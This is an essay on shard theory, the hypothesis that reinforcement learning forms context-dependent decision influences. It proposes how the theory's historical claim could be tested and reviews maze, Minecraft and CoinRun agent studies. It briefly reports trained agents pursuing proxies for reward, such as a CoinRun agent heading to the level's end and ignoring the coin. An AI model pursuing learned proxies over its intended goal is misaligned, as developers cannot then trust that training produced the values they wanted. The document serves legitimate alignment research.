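# Tracing a trained agent's decision influences back to the reinforcement that formed them

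## What shard theory says about where decision influences come from

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how learning from reward forms an agent's values. AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022 and meant it to apply to both people and artificial neural networks. In their account, a trained agent's choices come from many separate influences, called shards, rather than from a single overall goal. Each shard is active only in some situations, and it exists because reward strengthened it in the past.

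A craving for sweets that sets in only when sweets are in sight would be an everyday example of a decision influence. Anyone can observe that the craving exists and roughly when it sets in. Claims that past rewards produced it, and about which ones did, concern the agent's training rather than its present behaviour. Developers can in principle record an artificial agent's training down to single updates of the network, so if such claims can be tested for any agent, they should be testable for an artificial one.

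### How reward changes a network

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward. A policy is a function, here a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to probabilities of actions. The current policy plays through an episode, such as one attempt at a maze, or writes one response if it is a language model. An episode or response that the algorithm then uses for training is called a rollout. At some point, a rule the developers wrote or a human overseer assigns a reward, which is a number.

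The raw number is a poor guide to whether an action deserves credit. An action that led to 5 points looks good until one learns that the policy averages 8 from the same state. Many algorithms therefore work with the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state, which in this case is −3. The simplest policy-gradient update (the family of methods that adjust the policy directly) is then

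$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, α for a small step size, A(s, a) for the advantage of action a in state s, and π for the policy. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that increases the log-probability of the chosen action fastest. The update moves the parameters in this direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

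A toy example shows which weights reinforcement changes. Suppose an agent can either reach out or turn away, and its probability of reaching is a logistic function of a weighted sum of two detectors' outputs, one for juice and one for dogs. Each detector outputs 1 when its object is in view and 0 otherwise. The agent sees juice and no dog, reaches despite having only a 20% probability of doing so, and receives an advantage of +1. The gradient for the juice weight is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The gradient for the dog weight is zero because the dog detector output 0, so that weight doesn't change whatever the advantage is. With a step size of 0.5, the juice weight rises by 0.4, and the probability of reaching the next time juice appears alone rises to about 27%. If the advantage had been −1, the probability would have fallen to about 14%.

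The same is true in a deep network. Under the plain update above, a connection changes in proportion to the activity it received during the decision, so a connection that received none doesn't change. This is why people say that reward strengthens whatever computation produced the action. It also ties the strengthening to a context, because the features that gain influence are those that were active at the time.

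The phrase slightly oversimplifies, though. Units in a real network serve many purposes at once, and an update that favours an action also weakens active computations that pushed against it and can build new ones. Turner at first described reward as reinforcing computations that were already present. In November 2022 he corrected himself, saying that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, through computations that may not have existed before. The change also extends beyond the exact situation that prompted it. For example, an agent that already flees wolves and then gets an update after fleeing a bear may come to flee large furry animals in general.

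A reinforcement event is any occasion in training when reward led to a change in the agent's parameters. A reward that equals the policy's average doesn't count under this definition, because the advantage is zero and the parameters don't change.

### The child and the juice

Pope and Turner first developed their account for humans. They assumed that the cortex starts out roughly random and that the brain learns both by predicting its own inputs (self-supervised learning) and by reinforcement. Genes supply crude reward circuitry, which can detect sugar on the tongue but can't recognize juice.

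A baby first gets juice in its mouth by luck. The sugar activates the reward circuitry, and credit assignment, the process that determines which computations a reward will change, strengthens some of the computations that were just active in the baby's brain. The next time juice is within reach, those computations are more likely to fire and the baby is more likely to grab it, which brings more sugar and more strengthening. Meanwhile, the child learns through prediction a model of the world in which juice has a location and a taste, and the influence becomes tied to that concept. An older child can then head for juice it can't see, because thinking about juice now favours plans that end with drinking some. Pope and Turner use the metaphor of a juice-shard making "bids" to a planner, but they say little about how the brain would add up such bids.

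The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Turner was a postdoc, gives a social example in its announcement *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A friend's smile triggers reward, and credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke.

David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview from the same research group, suggests that the brain is rather bad at picking out which computations led to a reward. When a baby gets a lollipop, the brain may strengthen everything that changed in the last 30 seconds or so, including random twitches as well as the useful reaching movement. Udell expects the twitches to gain little in the long run because they don't reliably lead to more sugar, while the circuit that reaches for visible red discs does. If he is right, a single reinforcement event is weak evidence about what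 an agent came to value, and the lasting influences would be the ones that many events reinforced.

### A definition in two clauses

Pope and Turner define a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations" that are downstream of similar "historical reinforcement events". The first part of the definition describes function: certain contexts activate the computations, which then push the agent's decisions in some direction. Someone who has only the finished network can check this part by varying what the agent observes and watching what it does.

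The clause about history can't be checked that way, because it groups computations by the reinforcement events that formed them. Much of its meaning depends on the word "similar". The grabbing reflex, the memory of where the juice is kept and the plan to ask a parent for some are quite different computations, but they belong to one shard because the same sort of event, sugar from juice, reinforced all of them. Pope and Turner left open how similar the events have to be, and critics soon complained that the definition was too loose to identify a shard in a real network.

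A decision influence is anything inside an agent that measurably shifts its choice of action in some contexts, whatever its origin. A shard is a decision influence that also meets the historical criterion that its computations descend from similar reinforcement events. An influence could easily fail to meet this criterion because it might be left over from the network's random starting values or come from imitation. In a language model, it might come from pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text without reward. In humans, it might be innate, and critics have pointed to the high heritability of many human values as evidence that much of what people care about did not come from rewards in their own lifetimes.

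Reinforcement history gives shard theory predictive content. Without it, "a shard made me do it" would fit any behaviour. A comment under Udell's *Shard Theory* illustrates this with the well-known obedience experiments, in which people followed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. If their deference grew out of earlier rewards for obeying people who looked like that, a lab coat should trigger it and a chihuahua should not.

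### Wordings that differ about history

Pope and Turner's definition of a shard is the best known, but others came before and after it. Udell's August 2022 overview, which introduced the programme to most readers, defines a shard as a computation that a context activates and that steers behaviour. The overview discusses reinforcement around the definition, with the lollipop example just before it, but the definition doesn't require a computation to come from reinforcement to count as a shard.

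In the discussion below the overview, Turner includes the history again. He describes values as contextually activated computations "shaped into existence by past reinforcement", and adds that they "often steer towards their historical reinforcers". The second claim is separate from the first, because reinforcement could have formed an influence that now steers towards something else, and Turner's "often" allows for this. He also drops the requirement that the events be similar, so his description covers where a computation came from but not which computations belong together.

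Turner's example is his aversion to taking COVID tests, which he connects with having tested positive and facing isolation alone. He admits that calling such a narrow reaction a value stretches the word. I worry more that he reasons backward from the aversion to its history, inferring that credit assignment must have downweighted the decision to take the test. The inference is plausible, but people have no record of their own credit assignment to check it against.

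By October, CHAI was summarising shards as influences on decision-making "formed by reinforcement events", again without requiring the events to be similar. The Alignment Forum wiki entry on shard theory, which Udell and Noosphere89 wrote with others, returns to defining shards by their function. It describes them as computations that steer behaviour in biological or artificial neural networks, and says that a shard that "garners reinforcement" becomes more likely to trigger again. Read literally, this means that a shard can exist before it has been reinforced, which Pope and Turner's definition rules out. The difference matters in practice for language models, because they start reinforcement learning with concepts from pretraining, including the concept of reward, and reward may only strengthen what is already there. Turner has since acknowledged that he overlooked this in 2022.

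In December 2022, a sympathetic critic summarised shard theory in nine theses. The first is that agents are well modelled as made of shards, glossed as "contextually activated decision influences". This gloss describes shards only by their function. In explaining the thesis, the critic adds that values must come from past reinforcement events, and treats this requirement as what makes shard theory narrower than rival models of the mind. The link to reinforcement is therefore a claim about shards rather than part of what the word means.

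The definition affects what researchers must show to test the theory. If descent from reinforcement is part of the definition, then "shards come from reinforcement" is true by stipulation, and the open question is whether the influences in a given agent are shards at all. Under the looser wording, shards are easy to find, but researchers still have to show that reinforcement formed them. A researcher who finds a context-dependent influence and calls it a shard under the looser wording can't then use the strict definition to conclude that reinforcement formed it.

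### The theses that rest on history

Several of the nine theses depend on the idea that an agent's reinforcement history affects its later decisions. One is that reinforcement shapes the bids that shards make. For example, a child's juice-shard should bring up memories of juice in situations like those where doing so led to juice in the past, but it should have no special tendency to try a tactic that the child has never tried.

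The first of these is that value formation is very path dependent, meaning that an agent's final values depend on the order and content of its early experience. Nobody disputes a weak form of this claim. For example, an agent might keep a running estimate of how good each action is, start with estimates that are all too low, and always pick the action that currently looks best. The first action that brings any reward will then look better than every untried one, and in an unchanging environment the agent will repeat it forever. Path dependence has also been seen in language models. Copies of BERT, an early language model, generalised differently when they differed only in random seed and in the order of their fine-tuning examples.

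Shard theorists expect almost all current reinforcement learning to be highly path dependent, because the policy's actions help determine its training data. For example, an early influence that steers the agent towards juice also steers it towards further rewards for seeking juice. Udell extends this to deliberate choice with the example of a student who turns down a prestigious law school because she expects it to feed an egoistic streak she dislikes. In effect, she avoids the reinforcement events that would strengthen that streak. As a commenter pointed out to him, any agent with goals to protect would do the same, whether or not it was made of shards, so the example only weakly supports the theory.

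One argument against strong path dependence is that training selects for high reward. If the tasks are varied enough, an idiosyncratic value that matches the reward only imperfectly will eventually lead the agent to miss some reward, and further training should weaken that value. Better exploration would also remove cases like the agent stuck on its first route. How much this reduces path dependence is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how broad the training is.

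The other major claim is that developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the reward schedule, meaning which situations are rewarded and when. This requires much more than path dependence, because final values could depend heavily on training history and still be unpredictable if small differences in training grew into large ones or if the random starting parameters decided the outcome. Training histories would have to be stably related to the values that result, and developers would have to know that relation well enough to work out what training produces the values they want. Turner has sketched such a curriculum for a hypothetical AI that cares about diamonds.

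Some evidence from small networks suggests that the starting parameters affect what a network learns. The critic who compiled the theses trained four one-layer transformers to do modular addition, a task that such networks solve using a handful of frequencies. All four had the same data and settings, and each update used the full dataset, so the order of examples couldn't differ. Three of the networks settled on four key frequencies and one on three, where an earlier model of the same kind had used five, and the frequencies differed between networks. Although these networks learned arithmetic from labelled answers, without any reward, and a frequency is not a value, they reached different internal solutions from identical training histories.

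## Stating the historical claim so that it could fail

On its weakest reading, the historical criterion holds for everything in a trained network. Each parameter ends training at its starting value plus the sum of all its changes:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta\theta_t$$

Here θ₀ stands for the parameters before reinforcement learning, T for the number of updates and Δθₜ for the change at update t. The changes also depend on one another, because each update affects what the agent does next and therefore what it learns from. In the toy agent, an update after reaching for juice doesn't change the dog weight, but it alters the later updates that do. In this way, every reinforcement event affects every computation in the finished network.

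The word "similar" doesn't help if a tester defines it after looking at the events, because any ten events will have something in common, such as a bright object on the left or an advantage above 2.

A claim that could be false has to identify some events as having mattered much more to an influence than the rest. To make such a claim, testers have to settle four questions that Pope and Turner left open: what counts as the influence, what counts as an event, what makes events similar, and what "downstream" means. Reasonable testers could decide differently, but they have to decide before seeing the results.

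### Four choices

The simplest way to define an influence is as a behaviour. For juice, the measure could be how much adding juice to an otherwise identical scene raises the log-probability of reaching. Anyone who can run the agent can compute this. But one behaviour can have several sources. In a podcast interview, Filan and Pope (2023) discussed food choices as an example. Filan, the host, skips the meat on a menu because he is vegan, not because he finds it unappetising. Someone who hates the taste would order the same dinner. We can't distinguish these influences by measuring the order alone, and any history traced from that measure might be a mixture of two.

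The tester could instead pick out a component inside the network, such as a group of neurons or a direction in parameter space. This is closer to the definition, which is about computations, and it might separate the vegan's principle from the other diner's distaste. But errors in the method for finding components would then carry over into the historical conclusion. There may also be no separate component to find. Behaviour is therefore the safer starting point, as long as nobody treats a result about behaviour as a result about components.

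An event could be a single assignment of reward, which is closest to Pope and Turner's wording. In many tasks, though, reward arrives only at the end, after hundreds of actions, and it doesn't identify the ones that mattered. A training record is a finer unit. It stores one step of a rollout, with the state, the action, the reward and the quantities the algorithm computed from them. Records show which decision the algorithm strengthened, but there may be millions of them, each with a tiny effect. Whole episodes are easier to leave out and to describe in words ("the agent found juice behind the door"), but they mix useful steps with useless ones. An update is the point where the parameters change, but it usually averages over a batch. If 3 of 64 episodes in a batch involve juice, the update mostly reflects the other 61.

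Looking only at rewards would also miss some reinforcement events. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and compute advantages from its predictions. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a distillation from a training programme for alignment researchers, points out that an action can therefore be reinforced because it led to a state for which the critic predicts high reward, even if the prediction is wrong and no reward follows. Training records capture such cases, which is a good reason to prefer them where developers have kept them.

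Similarity is the hardest of the four. Pope and Turner's juice example suggests grouping events by the source of the reward, and the *Disentangling* distillation similarly groups everything that steers an agent towards picking up objects into one "pick up object" shard. This criterion is easy to fix in advance, but it is useless for an agent that gets reward from only one source, because all of its events count as similar and the whole agent becomes a single shard.

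Grouping events by their states avoids that problem, and it fits the idea that contexts activate shards. The tester then needs a way to measure distance between states. Pixel distance would put two mazes that differ only in wall colour far apart. Distance between the network's internal activations better reflects which states the agent treats as alike, but activations change during training, so the tester must also say which saved copy of the network supplies them.

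A third option is to call events similar if their gradients push the parameters in similar directions. This ignores surface differences that didn't affect learning. In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, Drori goes further and proposes clustering the parameter updates themselves.

If a tester selects the most influential events and finds that their gradients are similar, though, the selection itself explains part of the similarity. To a first approximation, an event's effect on an influence depends on how well the event's gradient lines up with the gradient of the influence measure. If two events each have a cosine of 0.5 with that gradient and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whereas two random directions in a large network would have a cosine near 0.

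"Downstream" gets its content from a counterfactual. An influence is downstream of a set of events to the extent that it would have been weaker without them:

$$I(S) = f(\theta_T) - f(\theta_T^{-S})$$

Here f is the chosen measure of the influence, S is the set of events, and the last term uses the parameters that training would have produced without S. This does not specify whether the later training data stay fixed (the replay counterfactual) or the altered agent gathers its own (the recollection counterfactual), and the two can give different results. S is a set because many events can produce an influence together. If a thousand sips of juice each pushed an agent the same way, removing any one may have no measurable effect, even though together they account for the whole influence.

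### Three claims and what would count against them

Given these choices, the historical claim splits into three claims that can fail separately. One is specificity, the claim that a few events matter far more to an influence than the rest. For a run of 10,000 episodes, a tester could rank the episodes by their estimated effect on juice-seeking, retrain without the top 100, and compare the result with runs that leave out 100 episodes at random. If removing the top 100 weakens juice-seeking no more than removing a random 100 does, that counts against specificity.

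"A few" needs a careful definition, because shard theory leads us to expect that lasting influences come from many events. If 2,000 of the episodes involved juice, the influence may well survive leaving out any 100 of them. The tester should then leave out all 2,000 and compare the result with leaving out a random 2,000. If there is still no difference, specificity has failed in the sense that matters to the theory. The tester must write down beforehand the largest group that counts as "a few". Otherwise, they could keep enlarging the group until leaving it out had an effect.

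The similarity claim is that the events that matter most to an influence resemble one another by the measure fixed in advance. The test should compare them with other events from the same stage of training that have advantages of about the same size. Early events and events with large advantages may matter more for every influence, and that alone would make the top events look alike. If the top events are no more alike than the matched ones, the similarity claim is wrong for that influence.

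Separation is the claim that different influences trace to different groups of events. Suppose the tester ranks 10,000 episodes by their effect on juice-seeking, ranks them again for dog-avoidance, and takes the top 100 from each ranking. Two random lists of that length would share one episode on average. If these share 60, the same events shaped both influences and separation fails. Retraining is a stronger test: leaving out the juice episodes should weaken juice-seeking without weakening dog-avoidance, and leaving out the dog episodes should do the reverse. Some overlap is expected, since shard theorists accept that credit assignment is noisy, and on one version of the theory shards are only the dense regions of a continuous distribution. The tester therefore also has to say in advance how much overlap would count against separation.

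| Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A few events dominate, they are alike, and other influences trace to other events | Supports the historical claim for the influences tested |
| A few events dominate but are no more alike than matched events | Reinforcement formed the influence, but it isn't a shard by Pope and Turner's definition |
| The same events dominate for every influence | Some events shaped the agent as a whole; no support for separate shards |
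| No group of events matters more than a random group of the same size | Counts against the historical claim |
| The influence is equally strong before any reinforcement learning | Reinforcement did not create it |
| Leaving out events changes the influence no more than a new random seed does | No verdict without more runs |

The last row is easy to forget. Retraining with a different seed can alter an influence by itself, so a single retrained network is rarely enough to settle the historical claim.

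### Is the theory too vague to test?

Critics of shard theory have doubted that it makes claims of this kind at all. One researcher, who models goals as utility functions, asked Turner whether a shard is a policy, a utility function that applies only in some contexts, or something else. The answer affects how to test the theory. If a shard is a small policy, a tester should look for habitual actions. If it is a utility function, the tester should block the usual route and see whether the agent finds another way to the same outcome.

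Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision, but replied that informal ideas can still produce predictions that others can grade. He had made one about an agent that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. Before seeing how the agent behaved elsewhere, he predicted that it would tend to head for that corner and search for cheese once there, because that was where reward had most strengthened its cheese-seeking. He contrasted this with the assumption that training picks at random among all goals that fit the training data, under which such behaviour would be very unlikely.

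This is a fair answer to the charge that shard theory predicts nothing. It gives less support to the historical claim, which the word "because" introduces. Someone who thought the agent had learned to associate corners with cheese, but had no view about which episodes taught it that, would have expected much the same behaviour.

Pope was more reluctant to commit to details. When Filan asked him in the interview whether a single shard can both suggest options and choose among them, or whether different shards do each, he declined to say, because that would be "confabulating a framework where there isn't evidence to support it". He preferred to discuss concrete cases, such as quick food preferences and slow philosophical reflection, which he thinks activate different populations of shards. His caution is reasonable, but it leaves a tester unable to count an agent's shards or say where one ends.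 A tester can still measure particular influences and compare their histories, since that doesn't require a full inventory of shards.

The *Disentangling* distillation raises a sharper objection. Its author agrees that reinforcement learning produces what the definition calls shards, but finds it hard to get any non-obvious, falsifiable prediction out of this for agents trained by policy gradients, writing that "definitions do not constitute theorems." Shard theory might be said to predict that actions followed by reinforcement become more likely after the next update, but to the author this feels "somewhat tautological". According to the distillation, Turner has said that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake.

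However, the tautology concerns only the next update. Specificity, similarity and separation describe what remains after thousands of updates, many of which overwrite or blur earlier ones, and the update rule guarantees none of the three. A network could follow the policy gradient exactly at every step and still end up with influences that can't be traced to particular events.

The distillation defines shards as computations that were *useful* for getting reward. But credit assignment can also strengthen useless actions by accident, like the twitches in Udell's lollipop example, and under this definition they belong to no shard even though reinforcement produced them. Pope and Turner's definition doesn't mention usefulness. Under theirs, a superstitious twitch that grew out of juice rewards would be part of the juice-shard, and a test of the historical claim shouldn't exclude it.

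The theory's scope is also unsettled. In the March 2026 discussion thread *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one commenter finds the theory a fairly good description of how current language models make decisions but "dangerously incomplete" for more capable ones, which might become coherent maximisers. Another is unsure whether it is meant to hold once a few goal-directed shards have taken control. Unless testers specify the agent and the stage of training beforehand, defenders can dismiss a failure by saying that the agent had already developed past the stage the theory describes.

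### Shards as loosely coupled subnetworks

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, was puzzled by the same vagueness and worked out what the theory would have to mean for a neural network. In *an ml interpretation of shard theory*, he interprets shards as relatively independent subnetworks, each producing a behaviour that was rewarded in the past. Each subnetwork becomes active to the degree that a new state resembles the states that led to reward before. The subnetworks then compete through a function such as softmax, which turns scores for the possible actions into probabilities.

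A simplified formula, which isn't Millidge's own, makes the role of history explicit:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \operatorname{softmax}_a\Big(\sum_k g_k(s)\, b_k(a)\Big), \qquad g_k(s) = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{e \in E_k} K(s, s_e)$$

Subnetwork k adds a score b to each action, weighted by the subnetwork's activation g. The activation is the average similarity K between the current state and the states in E, the group of past events that formed the subnetwork. All three claims are built into the formula, because each subnetwork has its own group of events and a state activates the subnetwork by resembling the states in that group.

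The formula also shows why a tester shouldn't compare raw probabilities. Suppose the agent can reach, turn away or wait. Reaching has a score of 2, all from the juice subnetwork, turning away has a score of 1, all from the dog subnetwork, and waiting has a score of 0. The agent turns away 24% of the time. Without the juice events, the score for reaching drops to 0 and the probability of turning away rises to 58%, although the dog subnetwork hasn't changed. The difference between the scores for turning away and waiting is still 1, so score differences like this one are better to compare.

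One alternative Millidge considers is that a network might use most of its computation to interpret the state, then take the one action that fits. Any shards would then be rival perceptions rather than rival behaviours. Another is that the network might be "one big circuit", in which each reward slightly changes everything. He found the evidence mixed when he wrote. The features of a well-studied image classifier were tightly intertwined, but researchers had isolated fairly independent circuits in language models. He knew of almost no such work on sizeable networks trained by policy gradients.

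Millidge's reading is stronger than the historical claim. Even in one big circuit, reinforcement events in similar states tend to push the parameters in similar directions, so juice-seeking might trace mainly to juice episodes without any juice subnetwork. Behavioural results from leave-out experiments can therefore support the historical claim without establishing whether Millidge's reading is correct.

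Millidge also says that much of this resembles behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through conditioning by past rewards. A reply under his post rejects the comparison, calling behaviourism wrong and importantly different from shard theory. But if testers treat influences purely as behaviours, they are testing something close to a claim about conditioning. Testing shard theory's claims about internal computations requires looking inside the network.

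### Identical networks with different pasts

Suppose a programmer takes an untrained copy of the toy agent and sets its juice weight to the value that reinforcement would have produced. The edited agent and the trained one now have identical parameters, so they reach for juice equally often and would respond in the same way to the same further training. No experiment on the finished agents can tell them apart. Both have a juice-shard under the definition in the wiki entry *Shard Theory*, which depends only on what a computation does, but only the trained agent has one under Pope and Turner's definition.

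Philosophers were arguing about cases like this long before shard theory, in a debate about biological function. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan tied a trait's function to its history. Roughly, hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped the owners of earlier hearts survive and reproduce. Karen Neander defended a related view in "Functions as Selected Effects" (1991). Such accounts are attractive partly because they make sense of malfunction. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is hard to explain if its function is just whatever it does now.

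In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Donald Davidson imagines that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks home and greets Davidson's friends. Davidson denied that it could mean anything by its words, or recognise the friends, since it had never met them. Others applied the case to organs, where it is awkward for historical accounts of function. On a strictly historical account, Swampman's heart has no function, however well it pumps. Millikan accepted such consequences. She offered her account as a theory of what functions are, and did not think that intuitions about the word could refute it. Her critics prefer to define function by what a part now contributes, and treat its history as explaining how the part got there.

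The case for a historical definition is weaker for shards than for hearts. Biologists need a standard by which a heart can fail, but testing shard theory doesn't require a shard to have a function it can fail to perform. Pope and Turner use history to group the quite different computations that make up a juice-shard. A purely functional definition has to group them in some other way, for instance by whether they steer towards the same thing, and it may draw the boundaries differently.

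Someone who has an agent's parameters and can work out their consequences doesn't need its history to predict what it will do. Nobody can do this for large networks, so training records may be the better guide in practice. History also matters to developers who want to shape an agent's values through reward. Prediction and shaping both require only a claim about causes, so it is best for a test to identify the influence by what it does now, and then ask which reinforcement events produced it. The test can then accommodate the edited agent, which has the influence even though reinforcement didn't cause it. But a tester could only discover that reinforcement wasn't the cause from a record of how the weight got there, and developers often release a network's weights without one.

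## Why studies of trained agents have rarely examined the history

Shard theorists set out to study training as well as finished networks. In 2022 David Udell, Michael Einhorn and Quintin Pope formed the core of Team Shard, a group that began investigating how an agent's reinforcement schedule relates to the values it learns. Ideally, the group hoped to learn how to produce chosen values reliably by changing the schedule, and then to examine those values inside the network. When a reader asked how this differed from older worries about agents acquiring goals of their own, the team said it expected that someone who knew a few key facts about the training could roughly predict which goals would form.

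This programme would have tested at least a coarse version of the historical claim, because it involves varying the reinforcement and then examining the resulting values. The experiments that followed mostly did not vary the reinforcement.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

The team's first evidence came from an agent that OpenAI had trained to play the game Minecraft. At its best, the agent could make a diamond pickaxe in about four minutes. It normally has to punch trees for wood, craft simpler tools and dig for diamonds first. Ordinary play can't show whether the agent values these steps for their own sake, because they are also the fastest way to make the pickaxe.

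Karolis Ramanauskas distinguished between the two possibilities by giving the agent a full stack of diamonds at the start. The agent still began punching trees and crafting basic tools instead of making as many diamond pickaxes as it could. Team Shard took this as evidence that agents come to value the steps that led to reward.

The team said that even a clean version of the result would have provided only one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds of a hypothesis. This version wasn't clean because OpenAI had also given the agent smaller rewards for the intermediate steps, and the agent was so erratic that it might just have been blundering.

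The smaller rewards matter less for the historical claim, since rewards for collecting wood should produce a wood-collecting influence. Imitation is a bigger problem, because OpenAI had first trained the agent to copy videos of people playing, and people usually start by punching trees. The habit may therefore have formed before the agent received any reward. A diamond pickaxe also requires two sticks and a crafting table, so some tree-punching made sense unless Ramanauskas supplied those as well. Running the same test on a copy of the agent from before its reinforcement learning would show how much of the behaviour was already there.

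### A plan for CoinRun

The Minecraft agent was hard to run and harder to train further, so the team moved to CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent gets its reward by reaching a coin. They planned to put a trained agent in unfamiliar levels with several things that had accompanied reward in training, placed so that pursuing one meant a detour away from another. If the agent took the detour, the thing it pursued must have influenced its decisions to some extent. The team expected everything that had regularly accompanied the coin to have such an influence, and wrote that shard theory would be very nearly falsified if only coins did.

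One commenter doubted that this would reveal much, because most machine-learning researchers already expect simple agents to follow rough proxies for reward. The commenter thought shard theory was more likely to fail for smarter agents, which might drop the proxies they had learned early on. The team also conceded that it had overlooked an earlier result from Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who had shown a CoinRun agent running to the right-hand end of the level instead of fetching the coin.

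The team planned to reproduce that result first, then study the training history by varying the training conditions and looking for patterns in the resulting values. Before getting that far, it decided to switch to text adventures and language models tuned by reinforcement learning, which it expected to be more informative.

### What the maze network shows about its past

The cheese-seeking agent that Turner had made his prediction about became the main test case for shard theory. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied it under Turner's supervision in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, but they did not train it. They used a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and colleagues had trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. In these mazes, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, and reaching it ended the episode with a reward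 of 10.

The analysis used almost nothing about the training history except this rule about where the cheese lay. The researchers put the cheese elsewhere and looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the paths to the cheese and to the corner. Using three distances, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The best single predictor was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top-right region, where the cheese had been in training. The shorter this distance, the more likely the agent was to go for the cheese.

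In a follow-up on the statistics, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner connect this to the theory, writing that the cheese and corner shards "seem to activate more strongly" in situations similar to past reinforcement events. However, they compared the agent's behaviour with a description of those events rather than with the events themselves, and they say they had not formally checked the training mazes for exceptions to that description.

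The description leaves out much of the variety in the training mazes. They ranged from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, and the smaller ones sat in the middle of the image, surrounded by walls. In a maze of 5 × 5 or smaller, the cheese could be anywhere, including close to the agent's starting square. The agent must therefore have received some of its rewards for cheese in the middle of the image, far from the image's top-right corner. A log of the training episodes would show how often this happened.

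On the historical account, resemblance to past rewards activates cheese-seeking, so the agent should be less inclined to go for the cheese when the fork in the path is far from the top-right region. In the researchers' first regression, the effect had the opposite sign. Peli and Alex treat this as a statistical artefact. That is reasonable, since the distance alone predicted the outcome slightly worse than always guessing "cheese" did, and its sign depended on which other variables were in the regression. But if we ignore the distance for that reason, we can't count it in favour of the historical account either. Resemblance to past rewards then predicts behaviour when we measure it from the cheese, but not from the fork.

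A better fit would not have solved the problem with separation, the claim that different influences trace to different events. All of this agent's rewards came from cheese, and in most mazes getting the cheese also meant heading for the corner, so the same episodes could have produced both influences. To separate them, a tester might compare training episodes in which the cheese lay on the way to the corner with episodes in which the agent had to turn off to reach it, but the tester would need to know which episodes were which.

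### Which of Turner's claims a finished network can test

In a discussion of the maze results, Turner listed several claims he thought the project bore on. Two of them concern the network as it is now. The first is that an agent has several goals, which different contexts activate, and the second is that these goals consist of small circuits that researchers can manipulate separately. The project produced real evidence on these two claims. For example, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, out of 128 at one layer, that track the position of the cheese. By raising a single activation in one of them, they could often send the agent to a place they chose. This is strong evidence about what the channel does, but not about how training formed it, because the experiment would have come out the same way if a programmer had written the channel by hand.

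Turner also claimed that one can use an agent's reinforcement schedule to predict which goals it will form. One can't test this on a single finished network, because it has only one schedule. The test requires several agents with different schedules, such as the fourteen related networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with other cheese regions.

His remaining claim about reinforcement is that we can predict from past events which goal a given situation will activate. Tests on the finished network can confirm such predictions, as they did for the one about cheese near the corner, but they can't establish that the past events are the reason. A network might respond more to cheese near the corner because of how its layers happen to combine the two signals, whatever the details of its rewards. Turner thought the team had looked for shards and found them. That is defensible if a shard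 is any context-dependent influence, but the question was still open under his and Pope's definition.

A later study of the same network, *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, looked more closely at how context affects the agent's choices. Cheese placed at different points in a maze without walls strongly affected those choices only when the agent was near it. The cheese's effect on the network's internal activations had largely faded about four squares away along the diagonal. The study calls the pull towards the corner "possibly a learned heuristic from training" but doesn't investigate the training. It also found that, without cheese or walls, the agent clearly headed for the corner only when it was near the edges of the maze. "Go to the corner" may therefore be a poor description of the influence one would want to trace back to training.

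Two web searches and one search of a preprint archive on 4 December 2026 found no study that directly tested the historical criterion on a trained agent. The searches were brief, so such a study may exist.

### Reasons that researchers have documented

Speed was one reason. Turner's team said it looked for the fastest way to get interesting information, and a trained network was already available. Editing it takes one pass through the network, while answering a question about history may take a whole new training run. The team's first idea for an edit was to subtract the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. This made the agent ignore the cheese most of the time, so it was natural to continue with edits.

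The team's choice of questions shows the same preference. Before releasing its results, the team asked readers to predict such things as how many goals the network had and how easily one could redirect it, but not which training episodes had produced a goal. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2023) collects four write-ups of the project, none of them about the network's training, and describes them as work on a pretrained network.

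The team had some access to training, since Mini trained a fresh network to reproduce the reward curve. *[ASoT] Policy Trajectory Visualization*, a short post from the same period, shows how a maze agent's preferred directions change as it learns, and notes that the agent learns to avoid different walls at different times. The post recommends watching policies develop, but it doesn't connect any change to particular rewards.

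The vagueness of "similar" was another obstacle. In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, Drori turned to clustering parameter updates because he was "not sure" when two assignments of reward count as similar. But storing enough updates takes a lot of memory. He suggests working with a small part of the network, or training the clustering model alongside the agent so that only recent updates need storing. He had not tried this, but wrote that "maybe someone should".

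### Reasons that we can only infer

Most training runs probably leave too few records for anyone to examine their history. The maze agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes a few passes over a batch of rollouts and then collects a new batch with the updated policy. PPO doesn't reuse the old batch, so developers usually discard it. None of the maze analyses uses a rollout log, but it is unclear whether Langosco and colleagues kept one.

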